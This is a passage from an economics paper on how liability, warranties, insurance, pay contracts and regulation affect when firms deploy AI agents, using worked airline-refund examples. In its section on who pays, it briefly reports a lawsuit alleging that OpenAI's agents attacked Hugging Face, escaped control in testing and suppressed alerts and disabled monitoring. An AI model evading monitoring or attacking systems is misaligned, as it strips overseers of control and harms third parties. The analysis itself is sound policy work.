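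In Choi and colleagues' model, whether damages must exceed the harm to end the rush depends on how much customers gain. If an unsafe agent does $100 million of harm and customers gain as much as the vendor, $61.6 million in damages is enough. If the agent does $50 million of harm and customers gain nothing beyond what they pay for, the formula still gives $50 million. Ending the rush then takes $11.6 million more than the harm, so damages equal to the harm would not be enough.

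### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful the firm was. Under negligence, it pays only if it fell short of a required standard of care. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, compare the two rules in a model of one company developing self-driving cars. The company decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch and what to charge. They fitted the model to American data for 2017, when conventional cars had about 7.4 accidents per 100 cars. They assume that makers of conventional cars pay for none of these accidents, so their results concern liability beyond what carmakers already face.

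If strict liability makes the company pay for more than 29% of the damage from accidents, it never develops the car. Below that level, a larger share delays the launch. It makes the first cars and those sold decades later safer, but makes the cars sold in between less safe. For the first eight years, the company makes the most progress on safety with no liability, and it is furthest ahead under the 29% share only after 20 years. Investment in safety pays off through later sales, and liability reduces both the number of cars sold and the profit on each, so the company has less reason to invest while those sales are still years away.

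Under the negligence rule, the company pays for all the damage done by cars sold before it reaches the standard and none done by cars sold afterward, so it invests heavily to reach the standard sooner.

| What a stricter rule changes | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Later | Later |
| Safety of the first cars | Higher | Higher |
| Safety in the early years | Lower | Higher |
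| Safety in the long run | Higher | No change |

A stricter negligence standard can delay the launch only up to a point. If the standard is very demanding, the company launches before meeting it and accepts full liability until it does.

Dawid and Muehlheusser find that adding no strict liability is better for society than adding any, and that a well-chosen negligence standard is better still. Under their formula for accident rates, a company with no liability launches its self-driving cars when they have 12 accidents per 100 cars a year. The best negligence standard is about 8.5 accidents, which is still worse than the rate for conventional cars. Launching at that rate is worthwhile in the model because some buyers value a self-driving car enough to outweigh the extra accidents.

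A carmaker invests in safety even without liability, because buyers who bear the cost of accidents will pay less for a dangerous car. This works only if buyers know how dangerous the car is, and an airline can learn little from a demonstration about how often an AI refund agent fails.

Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on the cost of making self-driving cars safer and chose values for which a limit exists, so the 29% figure is not an estimate of what real carmakers would tolerate. The company in their model also has no rival, which is a bigger problem for applying the results to a race. Waiting postpones its profits but never loses it the market, so strict liability can only add to a delay that is already long enough for the company. In a race, the same delay might only offset the rush to deploy. The finding that additional strict liability does harm therefore does not carry over to competing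 vendors. Self-driving cars also replace drivers who crash regularly, whereas a refund agent may replace staff who make few mistakes, so keeping the agent off the market for longer may do less harm.

A negligence rule also has an advantage in the two-vendor race. Suppose a court charges a vendor the full $100 million if it launched an unsafe agent without testing, and nothing if it tested first. When the risk is 20%, neither vendor launches early, and careful vendors owe nothing. But at a risk of 15%, the rule would still stop both vendors from launching early, even though an early launch would be worthwhile. The court would therefore have to judge both whether the vendor had tested and whether more testing was worth the delay. For that it would need good records of the vendor's trials, but most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of tests.

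### Evidence from manufacturing and medicine

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to show that the effect of liability on innovation depends on the product. In their model, higher liability discourages firms from developing products that are riskier than the ones they replace and encourages them to develop safer ones. This qualifies the argument, often made by critics of liability, that it discourages innovation.

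W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied large American manufacturers in the early 1980s and found that firms with higher liability insurance costs did more research, except where those costs were very high. This is only a correlation, and firms that do a lot of research may make products that are more expensive to insure.

In earlier work, Galasso and Luo examined state laws that limited the damages American patients could win for harms such as pain and suffering. Medical device patents fell by an average of 15% after these laws. The decline was largest in the fields of medicine where patients sued most often, but the number of highly valuable patents did not fall. The likely explanation is that doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits bought fewer devices that help prevent mistakes. Liability can therefore influence companies that are not sued themselves. If airlines have to pay for their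 agents' errors, they will probably demand more reliable agents from vendors.

Liability can also drive away suppliers. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. It won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patents for implants fell substantially over the next five years compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing, producing, testing or distributing an implant.

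An AI developer that supplies a model to thousands of vendors and earns little from each is in a similar position to DuPont. But a blanket exemption for developers would be riskier than the one for implant suppliers, because some of an agent's faults come from the underlying model, and often only the developer can correct them.

None of these studies measured when firms launched their products. They show that liability changes what firms develop and sell, but not that it prevents premature launches.

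### Who pays under current law

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes companies strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Victims will sue under national laws, which member states must update by the same date, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

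The vendor of a defective agent is liable as its manufacturer. The developer is also liable if its model made the agent defective. The airline is liable if it built the agent itself or substantially modified it outside the vendor's control. A victim can claim full compensation from any liable company, and no contract can reduce what the victim is owed.

Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data they use only for work. They cannot claim for purely financial losses, so a passenger whose refund is $200 short must rely on other laws. The airline cannot claim under the directive because only individuals can. The directive therefore gives a vendor little reason to delay a refund agent, but more reason to delay one that drives a car or manages a patient's medicines.

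Several provisions affect the decision of when to launch. A product is not defective merely because a better version appears later, so launching early does not by itself make an agent defective. A vendor can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the fault, but it cannot use this defense if it skipped a test that would have revealed the fault. A vendor that keeps control of the agent after the sale is also liable for faults caused by its updates and for failing to provide updates needed for safety, which makes it riskier to sell an agent first and fix it later.

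The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to sue companies whose fault caused harm through AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* argues that the withdrawal makes the product liability directive's coverage of software more important. Claims outside that directive, including most claims for financial loss, still depend on each country's rules.

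In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for the discount after flying. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy required passengers to apply before they traveled. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong advice, not an agent that moved money. The sum was also far too small to influence a launch date unless many passengers made similar claims.

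California has ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove their case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that someone else shares the blame. Depending on the facts, the developer, the vendor or the deployer may have to pay.

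On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and take the profits it made from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit also accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices. It alleges that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled. If California wins,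 OpenAI, which both developed and ran the agents, will pay.

Courts could discourage a race by taking the profits a vendor gained by launching early, even if its agent did no harm. Damages apply only when there is harm, so a vendor that launches without testing and is lucky pays nothing and keeps the customers it gained by going first. In the two-vendor example, if a court took the value of that first-mover advantage from any vendor that launched without testing, both would wait once damages exceeded $40 million instead of $61.6 million. However, it would be difficult for the court to work out how much of a vendor's profit came from launching early.

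The suit may also discourage other developers from publishing safety problems they find in their own agents. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### When firms expect not to pay

Damages cannot deter a vendor that has too little money to pay them, and one such vendor can lead a well-funded rival to launch early too. If damages in the two-vendor race are set at $55 million, two well-funded vendors may both wait, provided each trusts the other to. If one of them is instead a start-up with only $20 million, launching early gives it an 80% chance of earning $10 million in the first period and a 20% chance of losing its $20 million. Its expected gain is $4 million, so it launches early. The established vendor then earns about $0.7 million more by also launching early than by waiting.

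Catastrophes are an extreme case of the same problem. In Tan's race to build AGI, the size of a disaster does not affect who deploys first, because every developer suffers it equally. Making the developer that deployed liable for everyone's losses could change this, but hardly any company could pay the hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in Tan's example.

One response is to make solvent companies liable when insolvent ones cannot pay. In the European Union, a victim can claim full compensation from the developer if the vendor has gone bankrupt and the developer's model caused the defect. This gives the developer a reason to check who builds on its model, although the experience with implants suggests that some suppliers would withdraw instead. The directive also lets member states compensate victims from special schemes when the liable companies are insolvent, but these schemes do not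 deter a vendor unless the vendor's contributions depend on how risky its agent is. Insurance can also fail to deter a vendor if the premiums do not reflect that risk.

Firms also expect to pay less when victims cannot trace the harm. A passenger may never notice that a refund was $15 too small, and few would sue over it. If only a quarter of the harm leads to successful claims, courts would have to award four times the usual damages to have the same effect on the vendor. In the two-vendor race, damages would have to rise from $61.6 million to $246 million.

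Delay weakens liability further. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a vendor that expects to pay in five years needs to face damages about 1.6 times as large as one that must pay now to be equally deterred. Together with the untraced harm, this raises the $246 million to nearly $400 million, which many more vendors could not pay.

Better procedure can reduce these problems without such large awards. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. One person can also sue on behalf of many, which makes small losses worth pursuing. Interest that runs from the date of the harm removes the advantage of delay if the rate matches the vendor's discount rate. A court order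 to change a dangerous practice can take effect long before a judge sets the damages.

Even a vendor that is certain to pay damages may launch too early if it is too confident in its agent. A lone vendor that correctly puts the risk at 20% waits once damages exceed $40 million. If it wrongly believes the risk is 10%, it waits only once they exceed $90 million. Choi and colleagues cite Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, who found that a tax equal to the expected harm similarly fails because regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that regulators control an agent's experimental use and its public release in separate stages.

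## Contracts with managers, vendors and insurers

A company is liable for the errors of an agent it deploys, but a manager usually chooses the launch date. A manager who earns a bonus for launching and changes jobs before the errors appear has little personal reason to wait. Companies also use contracts to pass losses to each other. A vendor may disclaim liability for its agent's errors, and an insurer may agree to cover them.

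### Managers who may be gone when errors appear

In the first example, airline A's stand-alone date was month 6, given gains of $100,000 a month and error losses of $2 million that halved with every three months of testing.

Suppose the manager in charge gets a bonus of 1% of the agent's gains up to a fixed date, minus 1% of the error losses known when the airline pays it. For each launch date, the table shows the bonus the manager loses by waiting plus the deduction for errors, in dollars.

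| Month of launch | 20% of losses known | 40% known | 70% known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **4,000** | 8,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | **7,000** | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| 6 | 7,000 | 8,000 | **9,500** | **11,000** |
| 9 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 10,750 | 11,500 |

If the airline pays the manager's bonus when it knows of 20% of the losses, the manager does best by launching immediately. If it waits until it knows of 40%, the manager does best by launching in month 3. If it waits until it knows of more than 60%, the manager prefers month 6, as the airline does.

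The airline could instead pay early and reclaim money as more errors appear. If it knows of 20% of the losses at first, it must recover more than half of what the manager later owes, which may be difficult after the manager has left. Deferring the bonus also has a weakness, because a new employer can compensate the manager for forfeiting it. Even if every error counts, a small reward for speed can undo the arrangement, since an extra $2,500 for launching by month 3 makes that the manager's best date.

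Delegation can also make a firm invest too late. Grenadier and Wang (2005) model an owner who leaves the investment date to a manager, and only the manager knows how good the project is. The manager of a good project can claim it is poor and keep part of the proceeds. Suppose this lie would bring the manager $1 million on the day of the investment, and the manager discounts at 10% a year. The lie is worth about $820,000 today if the contract schedules poor projects for year 2, and about $670,000 if it schedules them for year 4. The owner has to pay an honest manager at least as much as lying would bring, so the owner saves money by making poor projects wait longer than they should.

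*Managerial firm's strategic investment decision in a real options framework* (Odabaşıoğlu, 2014), a preliminary draft, adds a rival that takes the whole market if it moves first. The threat of the rival brings investment forward, while the manager's private knowledge delays investment in poor projects, so the two effects can cancel out. A manager who lies also risks losing the project to the rival, so the owner can pay the manager less to be honest. When managers hide how hard they work rather than what they know, investment can come too early or too late, according to *Dynamic Agency and Real Options* (Gryglewicz, 2018).

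A bonus that aligns the manager's interests with the airline's will not stop a race, because an airline that fears a rival wants to launch early itself. A contract that makes the manager more cautious than the airline might stop one. In the example of adoption on a known schedule, each airline earned $36.2 million when they raced. Suppose instead that airline A's contract made its manager unwilling to go first. If airline B could see the contract and believed that A would not secretly rewrite it, B could safely wait until year 3.0 to launch. B would then earn $44.4 million, and A would earn $40.1 million by following, $3.9 million more than in the race.

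Existing pay rules address problems other than premature deployment. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover bonuses that executives earned because of misstated accounts, but not bonuses they earned by launching a faulty product. Bank regulators in Britain and the European Union make banks defer part of senior staff's bonuses. Neither rule shows whether recovering or deferring bonuses would affect how soon firms deploy AI agents.

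### Managers who copy each other

A manager may also deploy an agent because other managers have. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who worry about their reputations may imitate others' investments and ignore their own information.

Suppose airline A has deployed a vendor's agent, and a manager at airline B has tested the same agent with bad results. Everyone initially thought the agent had a 60% chance of being good. Half of all managers are skilled, and nobody knows which. A skilled manager's tests are right 90% of the time, and an unskilled manager's 50%. A's launch reveals that its tests went well, but B's bad result cancels that out, so the chance that the agent is good is 60% again. A good agent would earn B $10 million and a bad one would lose it $20 million, so B would lose $2 million on average by deploying.

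B's manager deploys anyway. Employers will eventually learn from A's experience whether the agent was good, and they think better of managers who judged correctly. With a 60% chance that the agent is good, deploying is more likely to look correct than holding back. If employers treated the decision as a sign of how the tests went, the manager could expect to be judged 45% likely to be skilled after deploying and 36% likely after holding back.

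The example above does not assume that skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would copy each other in this way only if they did, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is necessary only in a special case. Shared mistakes strengthen the effect, because two skilled managers would then rarely disagree, so a manager who contradicts another makes both look unskilled. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* also finds more copying when managers' information is highly correlated, as it is when airlines rely on the same vendor's test results. It finds less copying among managers who already have a high reputation.

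Copying can explain why launches come in bursts, but not why the first firm launched early. If people start out doubtful about an agent, the same concern for reputation can lead managers to reject a good one because others have. It can also keep a bad agent in use. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* models managers who put off ending failed projects until a shock to the whole industry makes their own failures stand out less. A manager with a poor refund agent might wait for a scandal elsewhere before withdrawing it.

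### When a vendor will pay for its agent's errors

An airline can ask its vendor for a warranty, a promise to pay for the agent's errors. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) analyzes when a seller without competitors will agree to give one. The seller's customers differ in how often the product fails them, but the seller cannot tell them apart, so it must charge them all the same price.

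Suppose a vendor sells a refund agent to eight small airlines and two large ones at a single annual price. The agent saves a small airline $500,000 a year on 100,000 refunds and a large one $1.5 million on 300,000. It gets 2% of refunds wrong, and each error costs the airline $100. The vendor could halve the error rate by spending $120,000 a year per customer. The table shows the highest price the small airlines would pay and the vendor's profit, ignoring its other costs.

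| | Price per airline | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No warranty, 2% wrong | $300,000 | **$3.0 million** |
| No warranty, 1% wrong | $400,000 | $2.8 million |
| Full warranty, 2% wrong | $500,000 | $2.2 million |
| Full warranty, 1% wrong | $500,000 | $2.4 million |

Halving the errors would save the airlines an average of $140,000 each, which is more than the improvement would cost. But the vendor could raise its price by only the $100,000 that a small airline would save, so it leaves the agent as it is. If it offered a full warranty, the vendor would make the improvement, but it would also have to pay a large airline three times as much compensation as a small one while charging both the same price. It therefore disclaims liability and sells the less reliable agent.

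The vendor would choose differently if the airlines that lose most from errors were not also the ones that gain most from the agent. Suppose the agent saves every airline $500,000, but errors cost half of them $100,000 each and cost the other half, which have complicated fare rules, $300,000 each. To sell to all of them without a warranty, the vendor can charge at most $200,000. With a warranty that covers the cost of errors, it can charge $500,000, pay out an average of $200,000 per airline and keep $300,000. Hua and Spier find that a seller in this position offers full compensation and makes every safety improvement that is worth its cost.

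Both examples assume that buyers can see how reliable the agent is. If they can't, a vendor without a warranty gains nothing by reducing errors, even if doing so would cost little. Hua and Spier show that the vendor may then try to reassure buyers by promising partial compensation for failures, but it still spends too little on safety if the customers who experience the most failures also benefit most from the agent.

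*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two AI providers in a market where only some buyers understand test results. Suppose a more reliable agent avoids $6 of errors per refund, but its slowness costs the airline $1 and running it costs the vendor an extra $2. The net gain is $3 per refund. If only 40% of buyers can interpret the evidence, however, buyers on average value the reliability at $2.40. Subtracting the $1 for slowness leaves $1.40, which is less than the extra running cost, so offering the better agent would reduce the vendor's profit even if developing it were free. At least half of the buyers would have to understand the evidence for the vendor to recover that running cost.

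Competition may not produce better warranties. *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?* (Choi and Spier, 2014) models competing sellers who, to attract customers who rarely have accidents, cut both their prices and the damages they promise.

A race gives a vendor another reason to refuse to offer a warranty. In the two-vendor race, when the first to launch kept 80% of the market, both vendors launched early and each earned $3.4 million. If both gave warranties that raised the cost of an unsafe agent from $50 million to $63 million, both would wait and each would earn $4.4 million. If only one vendor gave the warranty, it would wait while its rival launched, and it would earn $2.24 million. Unless buyers pay more for the warranty, neither vendor wants to be the only one offering it.

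### What vendors promised in 2026

According to *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, vendors typically supply agents "as is", exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and limit their total liability to the fees the customer has paid. They may promise to cover copyright claims against the customer, but seldom claims from people harmed by what the agent did. Reworked, a workplace technology site, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic decline to guarantee accuracy, and that major providers usually cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

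Suppose an airline pays $200,000 a year for an agent that overpays 5,000 passengers by $150 each, for a total loss of $750,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the airline can recover at most $200,000, and the vendor owes nothing for further errors once losses reach that amount. If the contract also excludes liability for such overpayments, the airline recovers nothing.

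PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes an agreement in which the software company Docker disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, even if the action was foreseeable. The customer must also defend Docker against third-party claims.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate. National Law Review advises them to seek liability caps at a multiple of the fees, and suggests that a vendor that refuses to cover inaccurate output might agree to human checks instead. The insurance broker EPIC (2026) recommends clauses that require a vendor to repair an agent whose accuracy declines, for example by retraining it within 30 days. Such a clause gives the airline a quicker repair but does not penalize the vendor for launching the agent before it was ready.

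These protections are probably uncommon. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that AI-specific terms were rare. Companies file only some of their contracts, so the unfiled ones may offer better protection. Hua and Spier note that American courts are less willing to override contracts between businesses than those with consumers, so the wording is especially important for an airline.

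### Paying for each completed task

An airline could pay for finished refunds instead of access to AI agent software. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) proposes that vendors run agents themselves and sell the completed work as a service. Some customer-service vendors already charge this way. When Intercom introduced its Fin agent in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation the agent resolved.

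Payment by result makes the vendor share the cost of failures, but it may do little to delay the launch. Suppose a vendor earns $2 for each correct refund and nothing for a wrong one. Its agent gets 90% of refunds right now and would get 95% right after three more months of testing. If the vendor waits, it loses three months of income and then earns about 5.6% more each month, so it would need 54 months after the delayed launch to recover the loss.

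The result changes if the vendor must also pay the $100 that each wrong refund costs the airline. Ignoring its other costs, the vendor then loses money unless the agent gets at least 98% of refunds right, so it has a strong reason to keep testing. But if the airline discovers only a fifth of the errors, the vendor keeps its $2 for each undiscovered error, and launching becomes profitable at about 90% accuracy.

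A vendor also gains from undetected errors if its agent marks doubtful refunds as complete instead of passing them to staff, so the definition of success matters. Intercom, for example, has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, though a customer might also do this out of frustration.

An airline can reduce this problem by having its own staff check a random sample. If they checked 5% of refunds, charging the vendor $2,000 for each error found would, on average, equal the harm from all errors. Hua and Spier note that courts are reluctant to enforce agreed damages above the actual harm, so the airline might do better to charge the vendor for the total loss estimated from the sample.

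### Insurance that rewards waiting, and insurance that does not

Insurance can remove a firm's reason to test. If airline A pays a fixed premium and its insurer covers 80% of the losses from errors, the airline bears only 20%. Like the manager whose bonus reflected 20% of the losses, it launches immediately. It would launch in month 3 if it bore 40% of the losses, and in month 6 if it bore more than 60%.

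A premium that depends on test results restores the airline's incentive to wait. If the insurer can predict losses accurately and charges their full expected cost, the premium is $2 million for an immediate launch, $1 million for month 3 and $500,000 for month 6. Waiting from month 3 to month 6 costs the airline $300,000 in profit but saves it $500,000 in premiums, so it waits until month 6.

Compulsory insurance could also restrain vendors that are too poor to pay damages. In the liability example, a start-up launched early because it stood to lose only $20 million of the $55 million in damages. Because the agent had a 20% chance of being unsafe, full cover at a fair price would cost $11 million. The start-up would then expect to lose $3 million by launching early, more than the $2.16 million it would gain from being first, so it would wait if its rival did.

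Insurers often lack the information to set such prices. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that for years ordinary business policies covered AI losses without mentioning them, because nothing in the policies excluded them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional wording that lets insurers exclude harm from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of this wording and quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers apply to state regulators to use them.

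The three exclusions concern injury, damage to property, and harms such as defamation, so they would make little difference to an airline whose agent sends wrong refunds. Cover for professional mistakes matters more for such losses, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading to this cover too. Many policies still do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) says this could lead to disputes over claims.

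Correlated failure helps explain insurers' caution. Suppose an insurer covers 100 airlines, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the risks are independent, the insurer has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of owing more than $5 million. If all the airlines use the same agent and fail together, it has a 1% chance of owing $100 million. The average loss is $1 million in both cases, but the second requires far larger reserves. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has said that there have been very few claims so far and that the industry needs to understand how these risks add up (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

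An exclusion gives a firm more reason to test only if the firm knows about it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports that many companies have lost their AI cover, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risks. An airline that doesn't know it has lost cover may launch as early as an insured one and then bear the whole loss.

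New insurers are trying to combine cover with checks on agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard that requires outside testing of agents. Such tests delay a launch only if a firm needs the insurance, perhaps because its customers insist on it. Insurers also compete for business, and one that requires fewer tests may attract the firms in the greatest hurry. There have been too few claims so far to tell whether insured firms deploy agents later or more safely than others.

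### Agreements between rivals to wait

Rival firms could also agree on a later date. In the adoption example, a joint launch in year 7.5 would earn each airline $7.6 million more than a race, but either could gain another $0.6 million by breaking the agreement. If each airline left a deposit worth $1 million today with a third party and lost it by launching first, neither would gain by breaking the agreement. An airline might still rush if it expected its rival to. A deposit of $5 million would remove that reason to rush, because at any time before year 4.7 an airline would then do better by following than by leading.

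Airlines that compete repeatedly may not need a deposit. Suppose they replay the simplest game, the first race to the bottom, with every major upgrade, and one breach ends their cooperation for good. A breach then gains an airline $1 million once and costs it $2 million on every later upgrade. Keeping to the agreement pays if the airline values profit from the next upgrade at least a third as much as profit from this one, or at least 58% as much if a breach stays hidden for two upgrades. Repetition doesn't deter an airline that deploys only once, because it has no future cooperation to lose.

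Competition law is a bigger obstacle. European Union law prohibits agreements between firms that limit technical development, unless they meet strict conditions, including giving consumers a fair share of the benefits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. American courts have been skeptical of safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work. A court that found the airlines' agreement illegal might also refuse to enforce their deposits.

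The suspicion is reasonable, because firms would choose the date that maximizes their joint profit. In the first example that date was month 9, which is closer to the social date of month 12 than month 6 is. But in the variant where passengers gained from quicker refunds and were not hurt by errors, the social date was month 3, so an agreement to wait until month 9 would have harmed the public.

A firm can usually decide on its own to wait. An insurer or a large customer can also require the same tests from every vendor it deals with. Each vendor then has less reason to fear that a rival will skip the tests, and the vendors do not have to discuss their launch dates with each other.

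## Disclosure duties, testing standards and waiting periods

A government can also impose the same rule on every competitor at once. It might require firms to publish their test results, set a minimum level of reliability for agents, or require a waiting period between announcement and launch. Requiring publication can lead firms to launch earlier, although it sounds like the least intrusive of these rules.

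### Publishing failed tests

If airlines had to publish every failure in their tests, each would learn from the other's tests as well as its own. This would not protect passengers in the testing race, where only the first airline to launch earns anything. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that firms learn faster but also launch sooner. So in the example, a quarter of bad agents reach passengers whether failures are public or secret.

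The earlier launch can hurt the public. The airlines launch when they are 80% confident that an agent is good, so on average they launch four good agents for every bad one. If a bad agent does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good, the average launch is harmful, and later is better. A government concerned mainly with bad agents would then do better to let firms keep their failures secret. If a bad agent does less harm than that, publishing failures helps because useful agents arrive sooner.

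The result changes if one firm publishes more than the other. Suppose airline B publishes every failure, airline A publishes none, and neither discounts future profits. A learns from both sets of tests and B only from its own. B cannot profitably launch before about 2.8 months, so A can test until then without the risk that B launches first. By that point A is 94% confident in its agent. A expects to earn $750,000 and B expects nothing. Only about 6% of bad agents reach passengers.

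Unequal disclosure therefore produces the best outcome in this model, but a government could hardly order one airline to publish its failures and exempt its competitor. A rule that raises disclosure equally for both can increase or reduce their combined expected profit. Suppose A publishes none of its failures and B publishes half, and a new rule makes A publish half and B publish all. In the example, combined expected profit rises from $375,000 to $464,000. If launching cost $6 million instead of $8 million, the same rule would cut it from $333,000 to $275,000.

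Whether disclosure helps or hurts depends on how reckless the race already is. Under Bobtcheff and colleagues' equations, more disclosure by both firms always hurts if more than half of bad agents would reach the market, and always helps if less than a quarter would. In a race between evenly matched airlines with a launch cost of $6 million, two-thirds would reach the market, so more disclosure would hurt. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that a government should reduce the advantage of winning before promoting openness.

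A government could also pay firms to publish their failures. Without a payment, neither airline publishes, because secrecy gives it an advantage. With a very large payment, both publish everything. In both cases the airlines are evenly matched and the race eliminates their profits. A moderate payment works best because one airline is then more likely to publish more than the other. In the example, the best payment is $750,000 for a published failure. Each airline then publishes half of its failures on average, and their combined expected profit, not counting the payments, is $375,000.

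Such a scheme would be hard to run for AI agents. Bobtcheff and colleagues assume firms cannot invent failures, but a vendor could collect the payment by testing an agent it already knew was bad. They also assume each firm commits to a disclosure policy before the race starts.

Medical devices provide some evidence of how firms react to published failures. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports of device problems. In *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, Kao and Cunningham (2026) found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to news about competitors' products. The drug firms Krieger studied also dropped projects when a rival's similar drug failed. Whether the decline was good depends on whether firms abandoned devices that would have hurt patients or were scared away from useful ones.

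### Giving firms a reason to look for harm

A firm can disclose a problem only if it has looked for one. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. Anything the investigation finds becomes public. The regulator can act only after the product is on sale. It can then run its own investigation, fine the firm if there is proof of harm, or try to ban the product.

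Figueroa and colleagues find that if the government designs fines, bans and the regulator's budget so that the regulator makes the best decisions, the firm has no reason to investigate. Suppose the firm is a vendor that would earn $10 million from an agent. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator should allow the agent even if nobody has measured the harm, so an investigation can only expose the vendor to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator should ban the agent unless someone measures the harm, so an investigation might prevent the ban. But the rule that makes the regulator investigate properly also fines the vendor the full $10 million, so the vendor gains nothing by preventing the ban.

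A fine of $4 million would leave the vendor with $6 million and a reason to investigate. But the regulator, which cares more about customers than about profits, would then investigate less and ban more worthwhile products. In the numerical examples, where total benefits are 2, this tradeoff is worthwhile once the expected harm reaches 1.65, but not when it is 1.49.

Competition further weakens each firm's incentive to investigate harm. In one example, a lone firm spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation, which gives it a 47.5% chance of finding out how harmful the product is. If two firms compete for the whole market and the one that spends more on development nearly always wins, neither investigates at all. If luck plays a large part in who wins, each spends 31% on investigation, and the chance that at least one finds out how harmful the product is rises to 52%. Competition can therefore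 produce more information than a monopoly, but only when a firm can divert resources to safety without greatly reducing its chance of winning.

The model describes products that firms cannot easily change, such as asbestos or lead paint. A vendor can often repair an agent, so it has a reason to look for faults even without a reward from a regulator. The warning still applies to faults that would be expensive to fix. If a law requires vendors to publish the failures they find but does not require testing, a vendor can comply by testing less.

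### Minimum standards

A minimum standard prohibits deployment until an agent is reliable enough. In the example of adoption on a known schedule, one airline deployed in year 0.65 at a cost of $31 million. If no agent can meet the standard before year 2, the race moves to year 2, when deploying costs $18 million.

Both airlines want to deploy first in year 2, so they may deploy at the same moment, which is the worst outcome for them. The table shows the effect of different standards if the airlines race as Steg described.

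| Earliest date an agent can meet the standard | Cost of deploying then ($m) | Chance that both deploy at once | Expected profit of each airline ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard (race in year 0.65) | 31 | 0% | 36.2 |
| Year 2 | 18 | 32% | 38.6 |
| Year 3 | 12 | 57% | 40.1 |
| Year 4 | 8 | 82% | 41.5 |

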